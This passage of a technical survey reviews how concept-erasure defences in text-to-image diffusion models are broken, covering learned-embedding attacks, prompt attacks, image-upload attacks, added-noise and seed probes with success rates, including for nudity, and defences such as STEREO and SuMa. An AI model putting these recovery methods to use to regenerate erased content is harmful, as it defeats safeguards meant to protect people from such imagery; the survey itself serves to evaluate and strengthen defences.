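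Even for the stronger defences, a low attack success rate (ASR) under UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't establish robustness to other attacks. AdvUnlearn trains against an inner attack that minimises the same loss as UnlearnDiffAtk, so its ASR of 21.13% mainly shows that the training worked against that kind of attack. Testing the rest of the embedding space requires an attack that searches it differently. When Yin and colleagues used word embeddings learned from pictures of the concept, AdvUnlearn's ASR rose to 57.75%.

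## Attacks through learned word embeddings

The attack that raised AdvUnlearn's ASR to 57.75% adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and learns its embedding from images of the erased concept, rather than searching for a prompt. Some defences that stop nearly every prompt attack fail against this one.

### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique behind these attacks, textual inversion, for a harmless purpose. It lets users show a model three to five photographs of an object, such as a favourite toy, and then ask for that object in new scenes. Textual inversion works at the first stage of the text encoder, where the encoder splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. These vectors are word embeddings, and the rest of the encoder turns them into the text embedding.

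Gal and colleagues add one new word to the table and search for its vector:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a noised latent of one of the example pictures, and $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a neutral sentence that contains the new word. UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the same loss but must return real tokens, while textual inversion can return any vector.

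A word embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 768 numbers, too few to store the photographs, so most of the detail in the new pictures must come from the network. This makes the method useful for testing erasure.

### Seven methods, one attack

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* presents Concept Inversion, an attack that other papers call CCE. It runs textual inversion on an erased model. Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights but is not allowed to change them, knows the erasure method, and can find pictures of the concept with an image search.

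They attacked seven methods, all from 2023. For each of ten everyday objects, they generated 500 images with the object's name and 500 with the learned word, and counted how often a classifier recognised the object. The classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of the original model's images.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Object's name | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | 0.2% | 60.1% |
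| UCE | Yes | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | No | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Average | | 9.89% | 57.94% |

All seven methods sharply reduced recognition when the prompt named the object, and the attack reversed much of that reduction for each. The average slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness because it includes two methods that only steer generation without changing the weights. For the five that change the weights, recognition rose from 3.5% to 50.0%. Results were similar for two celebrities' faces, where the average rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. For artistic styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how well images matched an artist's real work, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

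For nudity, the attack raised the average count of exposed body parts from 26 to 171, well above the original model's 100. But Pham and colleagues put the learned word in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts, and the original model had shown exposed body parts for only 382 of them. Their inputs therefore included a prompt for nudity far more often than the I2P prompts alone do.

The averages also hide some failed attacks. With Forget-Me-Not, churches and English springers stayed at 0% under attack, and chain saws reached only 0.2%. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion also appeared robust under ordinary textual inversion, but the attack worked once Pham and colleagues included each method's steering term in its loss.

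The attack is unlikely to achieve most of its recovery by teaching the model the concept again. Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They compared concepts that Stable Diffusion probably saw in training with concepts it probably did not, and they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a particular digit. Textual inversion worked much worse on whatever was missing from the training data, though reteaching could still explain a little of the recovery.

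They concluded that the seven methods act more like input filters than like ways of removing a concept. As further evidence, they gave the original model words learned on erased models, and it produced the erased style. These words seem to draw on knowledge that both models share.

### Why resisting prompts promises less

None of those seven methods trains against attacks. There is a simple reason to expect that training against prompts will not be enough to stop learned words. Let $E$ be the set of all sequences of vectors that one could feed to the text encoder, and $P$ the sequences that real prompts produce. Write $s(x)$ for the share of images from input $x$ that show the erased concept. Every prompt is a point in $E$, so

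$$\max_{x \in P} s(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in E} s(x)$$

Adversarial training on embeddings relies on every prompt corresponding to a point in the embedding space, so a defence that resists all embeddings also resists all prompts. A defence that resists every prompt can still fail against learned embeddings, because prompts are isolated points in a continuous space and the embeddings between them remain open to attack.

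AdvUnlearn is an example of how large the gap can be. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski et al., 2026) reports results for three attacks on models trained to erase nudity. Most of its rows match figures that *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad et al., 2024) published for 95 of the most explicit I2P prompts, so the two papers amount to one experiment with an added row. The rows for Ablating Concepts and RACE below come from *STEREO* alone.

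| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept Inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.05% | 25.80% | 89.47% | 66.31% | 14.13 |
| RACE | 3.15% | 30.68% | 11.57% | 83.15% | 20.28 |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 |
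| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% | 16.61 |

AdvUnlearn is the best defence in the table against the two prompt attacks, but Concept Inversion succeeds against it on about two prompts in three, the same rate as against Ablating Concepts, which has no adversarial training. On tench (a fish), Srivatsan and colleagues measured 91.0% for AdvUnlearn, compared with 97.2% for the original model.

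This is odd at first, because AdvUnlearn does train on embeddings. But its inner attack starts each search from a slightly perturbed copy of the concept's name, as Yin and colleagues describe it, and the search is short, so it probably never gets far from where it started.

### STEREO: search first, erase once

Srivatsan and colleagues designed STEREO to search further for vectors that bring an erased concept back. In its first stage, the developer erases the concept, uses textual inversion to find a vector that restores it in the erased model, erases that vector too, and repeats. Each round starts from a model that already resists the earlier vectors, so the search has to find a new one. Erasing synonyms is no substitute for this search, because Concept Inversion still brought churches back after Srivatsan and colleagues erased "church" together with its synonyms.

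Repeated erasing severely degrades the model's image quality, raising its FID from 14.13 to 50.32 by the last round, and Concept Inversion still succeeds 54.73% of the time. STEREO therefore discards this model and keeps only the vectors.

The second stage goes back to the original model and erases everything together. The target for the noise prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) + g(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(p_i)$$

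where $g(p)$ is the guidance term for input $p$, the difference between the original model's predictions with and without it, after some rescaling. The $p_i$ are the inputs to erase. The anchor $a$ is a longer prompt that contains the concept, such as "parachute in the sky" when the concept is "parachute". Adding the anchor and subtracting the parachute leaves roughly the sky, so the model learns what to draw instead. The average keeps a long list of erased inputs from overwhelming the anchor.

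The new target and the learned vectors both contribute to robustness. With the new target alone, Concept Inversion succeeded 46.31% of the time on nudity. Adding one learned vector lowered the rate to 8.42%, and adding two lowered it to 4.21%. When Srivatsan and colleagues used the same vectors with ESD's loss instead, the attack succeeded 35.78% of the time and FID rose to 38.06. With the loss from Ablating Concepts, the attack succeeded 86.31% of the time.

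Concept Inversion's 4.21% success rate should be discounted somewhat, since STEREO trains against the same kind of search, though with different example pictures. The results for UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell are stronger evidence of robustness, because STEREO never trained on either attack and they succeeded only 4.21% and 2.10% of the time. The nesting argument predicts this for a defence that covers the larger space. Protection was weaker for Van Gogh's style, where Concept Inversion still succeeded 17% of the time.

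Estimates of how much STEREO reduces image quality vary. For nudity, Srivatsan and colleagues report a modest rise in FID to 15.70 and a fall in CLIP score from 31.33 to 30.23. For Van Gogh's style, they report an FID of 16.19, about two points above the original model's. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, reimplemented STEREO and measured an FID of 28.04 for the same style, eleven points above their score for the original model. They generated only 5,000 images for each score, which raises FID somewhat for both models. STEREO also took 23 minutes in their tests, compared with 12 for Ablating Concepts. Srivatsan and colleagues warn that STEREO may not stay robust when a developer erases several concepts at once.

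### How many embeddings bring a concept back

STEREO relies on a few vectors to represent all the others. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give a reason to doubt that this can work. They took an ESD model that no longer produced Van Gogh's style and searched directly over the text embedding, the encoder's output, for values that restored it. They started some searches near the artist's name and others from random text, and found a nearby embedding that restored the style in every region they sampled. Searches that began near the name moved away from it, as one would expect if ESD had blocked mainly that neighbourhood. They say that the other erased models, which did not include STEREO, behaved the same way.

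Poor erasure probably doesn't explain all of the density. Searches on the original model looked much the same, except that they stayed closer to the name. A full text embedding contains tens of thousands of numbers, so an attacker can make many small changes that add up. A defender can't realistically erase such embeddings one at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many embeddings may share a few directions. They erased one learned vector with Ablating Concepts and found that other vectors from the same search also stopped working. These had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more with the erased vector (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they ran textual inversion again on the erased model, they found a working vector whose similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They inferred that erasing a vector also disables others with a similarity to it of about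 0.6 or more. They also inferred that a concept is better described as a subspace, the set of all combinations of several vectors.

To test this, they collected vectors over several rounds and measured how similar each new one was to the subspace spanned by the earlier ones. From three vectors onwards, the average similarity exceeded 0.6. They then ran STEREO's second stage with two vectors and with three. Concept Inversion succeeded 85.32% of the time when two were erased and 3.21% when three were.

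The sharp drop at three vectors is unlikely to generalize. STEREO's results on nudity show no such drop, and most of the gain comes from the first vector. Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues complicates the 0.6 rule. They computed a single vector close to all three and erased only that one. The three original vectors stopped working, but the model remained open to new attacks, so blocking the known vectors evidently does not block the subspace.

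Their method, SuMa (short for subspace mapping), moves the subspace instead of pushing the model away from it. Early in a textual inversion run, the vector stands for something general, such as a cat, and only later for the particular cat in the pictures. SuMa collects late vectors $u_j$ for the concept and early ones for a harmless reference. It then trains the key and value matrices to reduce

$$\sum_{j} \|W u_j - P_V W u_j\|_2^2$$

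summed over all cross-attention layers. $P_V$ projects onto the reference subspace, so the loss measures how much of the output for each $u_j$ lies outside it. A second term keeps the reference in place, and SuMa adds the loss from Ablating Concepts. The table gives success rates for Concept Inversion and then UnlearnDiffAtk, followed by FID, for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erased concepts | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | SuMa |
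|---|---|---|---|
| Object types (e.g. golf ball) | 76%, 18%, FID 18.47 | 5%, 5%, FID 27.33 | 12%, 8%, FID 18.33 |
| Celebrities | 77%, 52%, FID 17.53 | 2%, 3%, FID 26.33 | 9%, 18%, FID 17.94 |
| Van Gogh's style | 83%, 3%, FID 17.73 | 0%, 0%, FID 28.04 | 5%, 7%, FID 17.18 |
| Characters (e.g. Mickey Mouse) | 95%, 3%, FID 18.37 | 3%, 5%, FID 27.04 | 17%, 19%, FID 22.34 |

SuMa is slightly less robust than STEREO but produces much better images, if one accepts Nguyen and colleagues' version of STEREO. SuMa does not suit erasing nudity, because the early vectors for that concept already represent nudity and leave no harmless reference to map to.

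When Nguyen and colleagues removed the Ablating Concepts loss from SuMa, Concept Inversion still recovered celebrities' faces at rates between 57% and 73%, but the vectors it learned didn't work in the original model. The researchers suggest that the attack builds a face from related knowledge left in the erased model, so recovery doesn't always mean that erasure blocked only the concept's name and left the concept intact.

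### When the embedding attack scores lower

Embedding attacks often do worse than prompt attacks on the same model, which should never happen if embeddings include all prompts. Against Ablating Concepts, Concept Inversion succeeded 66.31% of the time and the prompt attack Ring-A-Bell 89.47%. Concept Inversion also scored lower than UnlearnDiffAtk, another prompt attack, against both RECE (46.31% vs. 53.08%) and BARRIER (13.68% vs. 37.89%). In the six-attack comparison by Xiang and colleagues, it did worse than the best prompt attack against each of ESD, UCE and SalUn.

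These cases don't refute the argument, which is about the best input in each set. An attack returns only the best input it happened to find, $\hat{x}$, and

$$s(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \max_{x \in E} s(x)$$

A measured ASR is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is to learned embeddings. For example, Ring-A-Bell found prompts that succeed against Ablating Concepts. Each of these prompts is itself a sequence of word embeddings, so embeddings at least that effective exist, but Concept Inversion did not find them.

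This is partly because Concept Inversion doesn't search all of $E$. It learns one vector and places it in otherwise fixed text, while the prompt attacks change several tokens. Nguyen and colleagues say Concept Inversion has the wider search space, which is true for any single word, but it changes fewer words than the prompt attacks do.

The rest depends on how well the attack searches. On Van Gogh's style, Srivatsan and colleagues found that Concept Inversion succeeded 68.0% of the time against the original model and 95.6% against RACE. Erasing the style is unlikely to have made the model better at it, so the 68.0% probably reflects a poor search. Beerens and colleagues report a clearer case. After the SPM method had erased churches, the model still drew one for 84.6% of plain requests, but UnlearnDiffAtk, starting mostly from random tokens, succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

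The paper's prompt attack, RECORD, changes one token at a time and keeps a change only if it lowers the loss. With the same number of tokens as the older attacks, it raised the best success rate against AdvUnlearn from 2.8% to 33.0% on Van Gogh's style and from 7.0% to 57.0% on churches. On nudity, it succeeded 39.2% of the time, barely more than the 38.4% for a plain request. Much of AdvUnlearn's apparent robustness on the first two concepts was due to the weakness of the older attacks.

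The choice of loss can decide which type of attack looks stronger. Beerens and colleagues ran two embedding searches on an SPM model that had unlearned parachutes. The search that matched the noise added to the pictures succeeded 73.6% of the time, and the one that matched the original model's predictions succeeded 46.6% of the time. RECORD, a different type of attack, succeeded 60.4% of the time. The number of samples also matters, more for some concepts than others. When Yin and colleagues used ten samples instead of 100, resemblance fell most for nudity (from 26.16 to 23.35) and barely changed for Van Gogh's style (from 27.27 to 27.24).

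AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged, so this is a rare case where the success rate available to an attacker who can supply text embeddings directly is known in advance. Such an attacker could use the original encoder's embedding for "parachute", and the model would draw parachutes as often as it did before erasure, 84.0% of the time. The two searches by Beerens and colleagues reached 46.6% and 44.8%. Without the known rate for comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken those figures for partial robustness.

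## Probing with partial images and added noise

The attacks described so far all change the text input. A tester can also leave a prompt such as "a picture of a church" unchanged and interfere with the image while the model generates it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) did this in several ways to test whether an erased model has lost a concept or only avoids generating it. They call their tests probes because the aim is diagnosis. One probe uses the original model, and anyone with access to that model could generate the concept without attacking the erased one.

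### Avoidance and removal

Bayes' rule splits the probability of an image $x$, given a prompt $c$, into two factors:

$$P_\theta(x \mid c) \;\propto\; P_\theta(x)\; P_\theta(c \mid x)$$

$P_\theta(x)$ is how likely the model is to produce the image $x$ regardless of the prompt, and $P_\theta(c \mid x)$ is how strongly the prompt $c$ steers the model towards that image. A developer can stop a model from drawing churches by changing either factor. In avoidance, the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but images of churches remain about as likely as before, and some other input may still produce them. In removal, $P_\theta(x)$ falls for images of churches. The word "church" still steers the model towards them, but the model draws something similar instead.

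The final version of the paper, which Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, defines removal as lowering a concept's unconditional likelihood, possibly far enough to remove the concept altogether. The preprint described a stricter ideal, in which the model would keep no residual knowledge of the concept and would not generate it under any circumstances. The later definition is easier to work with because likelihood is a matter of degree and no finite set of tests can establish that no knowledge remains.

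### Seven methods, thirteen concepts

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used UCE, both variants of ESD, RECE, STEREO and two methods that try to lower the concept's likelihood more directly. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on 500 images of the concept, so the model gets worse at denoising them. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily. If that copy has weights $\theta^{+}$, the developer then moves the original weights the opposite way:

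$$\theta = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^*)$$

Two probes give each erased model a partial image. For inpainting, the tester cuts a square out of the middle of an image of the concept and has the model fill it. For completion, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. A third probe adds extra noise after every step. The final version of the paper also includes a classifier-guidance probe, which uses a small classifier, trained on latents to detect the concept, to steer the image towards the concept at each step.

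The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, along with the same models' results under UnlearnDiffAtk and learned words. The last row gives the recognition rate for other concepts, where higher is better. The row above it is calculated from the others and excludes inpainting, where most of the picture is already given.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
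|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Learned word | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
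| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 47.8 | – | 33.3 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Guidance and extra noise | 75.6 | 73.3 | – | 36.7 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Highest, without inpainting | 75.6 | 73.3 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 6.5 |
| Other concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The two guidance rows come from Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a summary of the paper's final version. The summary gives no guidance figures for ESD-u. Its other figures match the preprint's, so the results that appear in both versions do not seem to have changed.

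Only gradient ascent resisted nearly all attempts to recover the concept. RECE is about as robust under UnlearnDiffAtk (7.2%, against 6.5% for gradient ascent), but when images were completed after ten steps, the concept came back in 45.4% of completions for RECE and 3.2% for gradient ascent. STEREO has the lowest rate under UnlearnDiffAtk, but the concept came back in 21.2% of its completions.

These results may not generalize to nudity or violence, the concepts that developers most often want to erase for safety, because neither was among the 13 concepts tested. ESD may also look weaker here than it should, because Lu and colleagues trained the ESD models for 200 steps, whereas the original recipe used 1,000.

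### How much of the picture the tester supplies

The inpainting row is close to worthless as it stands. The missing square covers about a fifth of the picture, but the classifier scores the whole picture, so it can still recognise a church with a strange patch in the middle from the four fifths that the erased model did not generate. The seven methods differ by only 7.4 points, and the original model scores 77.7%. Filling the square with grey, or with the output of a model trained without the concept, would have been a useful control. Without one, we cannot tell how much of gradient ascent's 61.7% is due to the method.

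Lu and colleagues also computed a CLIP score for the filled square alone, which is a fairer measure. The original model scored 29.5, and the unlearned models ranged from 26.9 for UCE down to 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had resisted learned words far better than RECE, but its score here was close to RECE's (25.9 against 26.3), and it filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. But the scores for a single method vary by two or three points, as much as most of the gaps between methods. The painting is also an easy case, because brushstrokes run into the hole from all four sides and a model may be able to continue them without much knowledge of Van Gogh.

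Completion is better evidence, though it also gives the unlearned model part of the answer. The early steps of generation settle the layout and rough shapes, so after ten steps the original model may already have outlined a steeple. Let $r(k)$ be the recognition rate when the original model does the first $k$ of 50 steps and the unlearned model does the rest. Then $r(0)$ is the unlearned model's rate for an ordinary request, and $r(50)$ is the original model's 78.0%, however thorough the erasure. Since the rate has to rise at some point, the important result is how early it rises.

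For UCE it rises almost at once, from 4.4% to 42.7% after five steps and 62.1% after ten. Gradient ascent works as a rough control. It received the same head start and can still draw many unrelated things, but it reached only 3.2%. The head start is therefore not enough by itself, and the UCE model must be contributing much of the church. STEREO is harder to read. Its rate goes from 3.2% at five steps to 21.2% at ten, and either the erased model's own knowledge or the original model's longer run could explain the jump. (For RECE, the preprint has the same CLIP score at five and ten steps, 28.82, while the recognition rate rises by nine points. One of the two scores is probably a copying error.)

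### Uploaded pictures

Completion requires the original model, but many image generators can start from a picture that the user uploads, which helps the model in a similar way. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces RECALL, an attack that exploits this feature. The attacker has the erased model's weights and one picture of the concept, and leaves the prompt unchanged. RECALL starts with a mostly noisy input image and adjusts the image's latent until the erased model predicts the same noise for it as for the picture of the concept.

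Liu and colleagues tested RECALL on ten erasure methods and compared it with supplying the picture without a search. They also ran versions of the noise and classifier probes. The success rates are averages over the ten methods, and the nudity prompts come from I2P.

| Input or attack | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 24.3% | 59.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
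| Picture alone | 9.0% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
| Prompt and picture | 27.7% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| Extra noise | 40.3% | 56.0% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Classifier guidance | 57.0% | 48.0% | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.9% | 97.2% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| RECALL | 80.8% | 97.4% | 73.4% | 97.0% |

RECALL's 97.0% rate on parachutes is little evidence about erasure. The picture alone, with no prompt and no search, produced a parachute 83.2% of the time, so the models were largely returning what they had received. For Van Gogh's style, RECALL did no better than UnlearnDiffAtk, and a plain request already worked more than half the time. The results for nudity and churches are the informative ones, because the picture added little by itself and the search raised the rate from 27.7% to 80.8% for nudity and from 34.6% to 73.4% for churches.

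On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 8.45% of the time, Concept Inversion 37.32% and RECALL 60.56%. This is unsurprising because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net, which completes a half-formed image, unchanged. Other methods held up better on churches, where RECALL succeeded against Receler only 20% of the time and against RECE 46%, slightly less than UnlearnDiffAtk's 52%.

RECALL is unlikely to be simply copying nudity or churches from the attacker's picture, even though its search keeps mixing a little of that picture back in. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting images vary about as much as images from text prompts, and far more than images the models made from the picture alone. Three other pictures worked about as well. It's still unclear from these findings how much of any one image came from the model.

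RECALL itself is less of a threat to a hosted service because it requires the model's weights. Combining a prompt with a picture is a greater concern, because any user who can upload a photo can do it. For parachutes, this raised the average success rate from 19.0% to 69.2%.

### Extra noise and a classifier's push

The extra-noise probe requires neither gradients nor an input image. If erasure only steers a deterministic sampler away from the concept, random noise added during sampling may bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different amounts of added noise and kept the one that best matched the concept's name.

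This crude method did better than UnlearnDiffAtk on both ESD variants, with 30.7% versus 21.0% for ESD-x and 27.7% versus 16.6% for ESD-u. Much of the effect does not depend on unusual noise. With a standard sampler that adds the normal amount of randomness, the concept came back 20.6% of the time for ESD-x, 13.8% for ESD-u and 18.3% for UCE. For UCE, that is about four fifths of the total rise from the 4.4% measured on an ordinary request. Choosing the best of 24 images probably explains some of the remainder. Developers should find the standard-sampler result more worrying than the probe, because many users choose such a sampler without intending to attack the model.

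In some cases, the added noise brought back a church after both UnlearnDiffAtk and a learned word had failed. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues name gradient ascent and STEREO among the models where this happened. On their page for the final version, they name UCE and the two ESD variants, which agrees better with the rates in the table. Liu and colleagues extended the result to nudity, where added noise raised the average from 24.3% to 40.3%. For Van Gogh's style, the average fell slightly, from 59.6% to 56.0%, so added noise can also stop a model from drawing a concept it would otherwise have drawn.

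Classifier guidance restored more of the concept than noise did for every method with both figures. Combined with extra noise, it took UCE to 75.6%, close to the original model's 78.0%. The classifier learned from examples of the concept, but it cannot add the concept to just any model. Gradient ascent, again the best available check, reached only 4.1% with the same combination. Guidance therefore seems to recover something that UCE left in place. STEREO went from 5.8% with guidance alone to 20.3% with both, which by the same reasoning suggests that some of the concept survived, though much less.

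### What the model draws instead

In the last probe, Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of erasure, prompted the model with the concept's name at each stage, and used CLIP embeddings to track how the images changed. This probe does not try to recover the erased concept. The model should consistently generate one nearby substitute if the method removes the concept but leaves the prompt's influence on generation intact, and varied substitutes if the method interferes with that influence.

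Gradient ascent and Task Vector mostly produced a consistent substitute, while the ESD models produced a mixture. This is expected from the distinction, but there was already reason to expect varied images from ESD, because its training target is built around the prediction for an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. UCE could do so because its developer chooses the replacement.

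Across the probes, UCE and ESD clearly behave like avoidance methods, and gradient ascent comes closest to removal. Task Vector and STEREO fall somewhere in between, depending on the test. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, which seems right for the methods they tested.

Gradient ascent's resistance, however, may partly reflect general damage to the model, since its recognition rate on other concepts is 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. General damage alone can't explain the fall from 78.0% to 3.2%, but it makes gradient ascent a poor example of removing a concept while leaving others intact.

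### Why the standard cannot be zero

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a proof sketch. They assume that under a deterministic sampler, the erased model never reaches latents that correspond to the concept. Added noise makes every neighbourhood of the latent space reachable. At some of the newly reachable latents, the model's predictions still carry a weak trace of the concept, so the chance of generating it is greater than zero.

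The trace is an assumption of the argument, and it is the very thing the probe is supposed to detect. The conclusion is also too weak to tell models apart. Gaussian noise gives every region of the latent space some probability, so a model that never saw a church has, in principle, a tiny chance of producing one. No model can therefore meet a standard of zero, and the number of images a user may generate belongs in the budget. If each image independently shows the concept with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

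$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At $p = 1\%$, a user who generates 100 images has a 63% chance of getting the concept at least once.

The sketch's starting point also varies in practice. Even a deterministic sampler begins from random noise, which software usually draws from a number called the seed, and some seeds bring the concept back when no one is attacking the model. To measure how often this happens, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran each of 200 prompts for nudity on a fixed seed and then on 20 others, and counted the images that a detector flagged.

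The average failure rates for UCE and ESD hardly changed. With UCE, 35.5% of the images failed on the fixed seed and 33.5% on the 20 seeds. With ESD, the rates were 14.0% and 12.75%. One seed per prompt is therefore enough to estimate the average, but not to call a particular prompt safe. Among prompts that had passed on the fixed seed, nudity reappeared in 7% of later images with ESD, 25% with UCE and 55% with Forget-Me-Not. If every prompt that passed carried the same 7% risk, an ESD user who tried one of them ten times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one nude image. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts are likely to be much riskier than others.

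Komaei Koma and colleagues call this probabilistic forgetting. Some of it is chance unrelated to erasure. On the original model, 31 of the 200 prompts happened to pass on the fixed seed, but 70% of their later images showed nudity. The researchers offer a plausible explanation for why it persists after erasure. Only certain starting noises lead to the concept, and erasure training draws its starting noise at random. As erasure proceeds, fewer and fewer draws still produce the concept, so most updates are wasted. Training for longer would eventually reach more of the remaining starting noises that produce it, but would also do more harm to other images.

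Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, keeps the erasure loss of an existing method and changes how much each starting noise counts. Let $A_\theta(z_T, c)$ be a classifier's confidence that the image generated from starting noise $z_T$ shows the concept. The method weights the erasure loss for that image by

$$w(z_T) = \frac{A_\theta(z_T, c)}{\bar A + \gamma}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average confidence over the current batch and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero once the concept has nearly gone. In practice, the developer generates 20 images per update and trains only on the four with the highest weights. Komaei Koma and colleagues applied this to ESD, Receler and two further fine-tuning methods, EAP and ACE. ACE also applies its erasure to the predictions for an empty prompt. Each cell gives the result before and after.

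| Method | Flagged images out of 4,000 | Reappearance after passing on the fixed seed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 7% → 2% | 18.49 → 18.32 |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4% → 0.5% | 18.45 → 18.97 |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 25% → 10% | 16.70 → 17.75 |
| Receler | 693 → 326 | 12% → 6% | 18.66 → 17.27 |

Since only the sampling changed, the table supports both their explanation and the remedy. The detector that counted failures was not the classifier that guided training, and human raters largely agreed with the detector, so the models had not merely learned to fool one classifier. Failures also became less frequent in newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and the treated models were harder to attack with Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk.

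When the erased concept was an object, the remedy mainly improved accuracy on other objects. With Receler, that accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.9%, while recognition of the erased object also rose slightly, from 0.1% to 0.7%. The remedy works only with methods that train step by step, so it can't be applied to one-shot edits such as UCE.

Komaei Koma and colleagues claim a lower failure rate but do not claim a worst-case guarantee. Testing twenty seeds per prompt will usually miss a failure that occurs for only one starting noise in a thousand. An ordinary user will seldom encounter such a noise either, but an attacker with the weights can search for it directly.

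## Recovering an image from its starting noise, and what that proves

An attacker can find such a noise by starting from a picture of the erased concept and working backwards. This is possible in principle because a deterministic sampler turns a given prompt and starting noise into exactly one picture. Nearly every erased model that researchers have tried can turn the recovered noise back into the picture, which would seem to show that the model never lost the concept, but a network with no training can often do the same.

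### Running the sampler backwards

DDIM, the usual deterministic sampler, takes each step in two moves. It uses the predicted noise to guess the finished latent, then puts some of that noise back to reach the next, slightly cleaner level:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$$

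The $\bar\alpha_t$ are fixed numbers that fall from 1 for a clean latent to almost 0 for pure noise. DDIM inversion solves these equations for the noisier latent:

$$z_t = A_t\, z_{t-1} + B_t\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t), \qquad A_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

where $B_t$ is another constant from the same schedule. The difficulty is that $z_t$ appears on both sides, because the network has to make its prediction on the latent one is trying to find. Standard inversion uses the prediction for the latent it already has, $z_{t-1}$. Neighbouring latents are similar, so the error at each step is small, but the errors add up. Photo editors use the technique for harmless purposes, turning a photograph into noise and then generating from that noise with a different prompt.

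In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture. Unlike a learned word embedding, the noise is therefore large enough to encode the whole picture, so a faithful reconstruction doesn't by itself show whether the detail came from the noise or the model.

### Testing whether the noise is plausible

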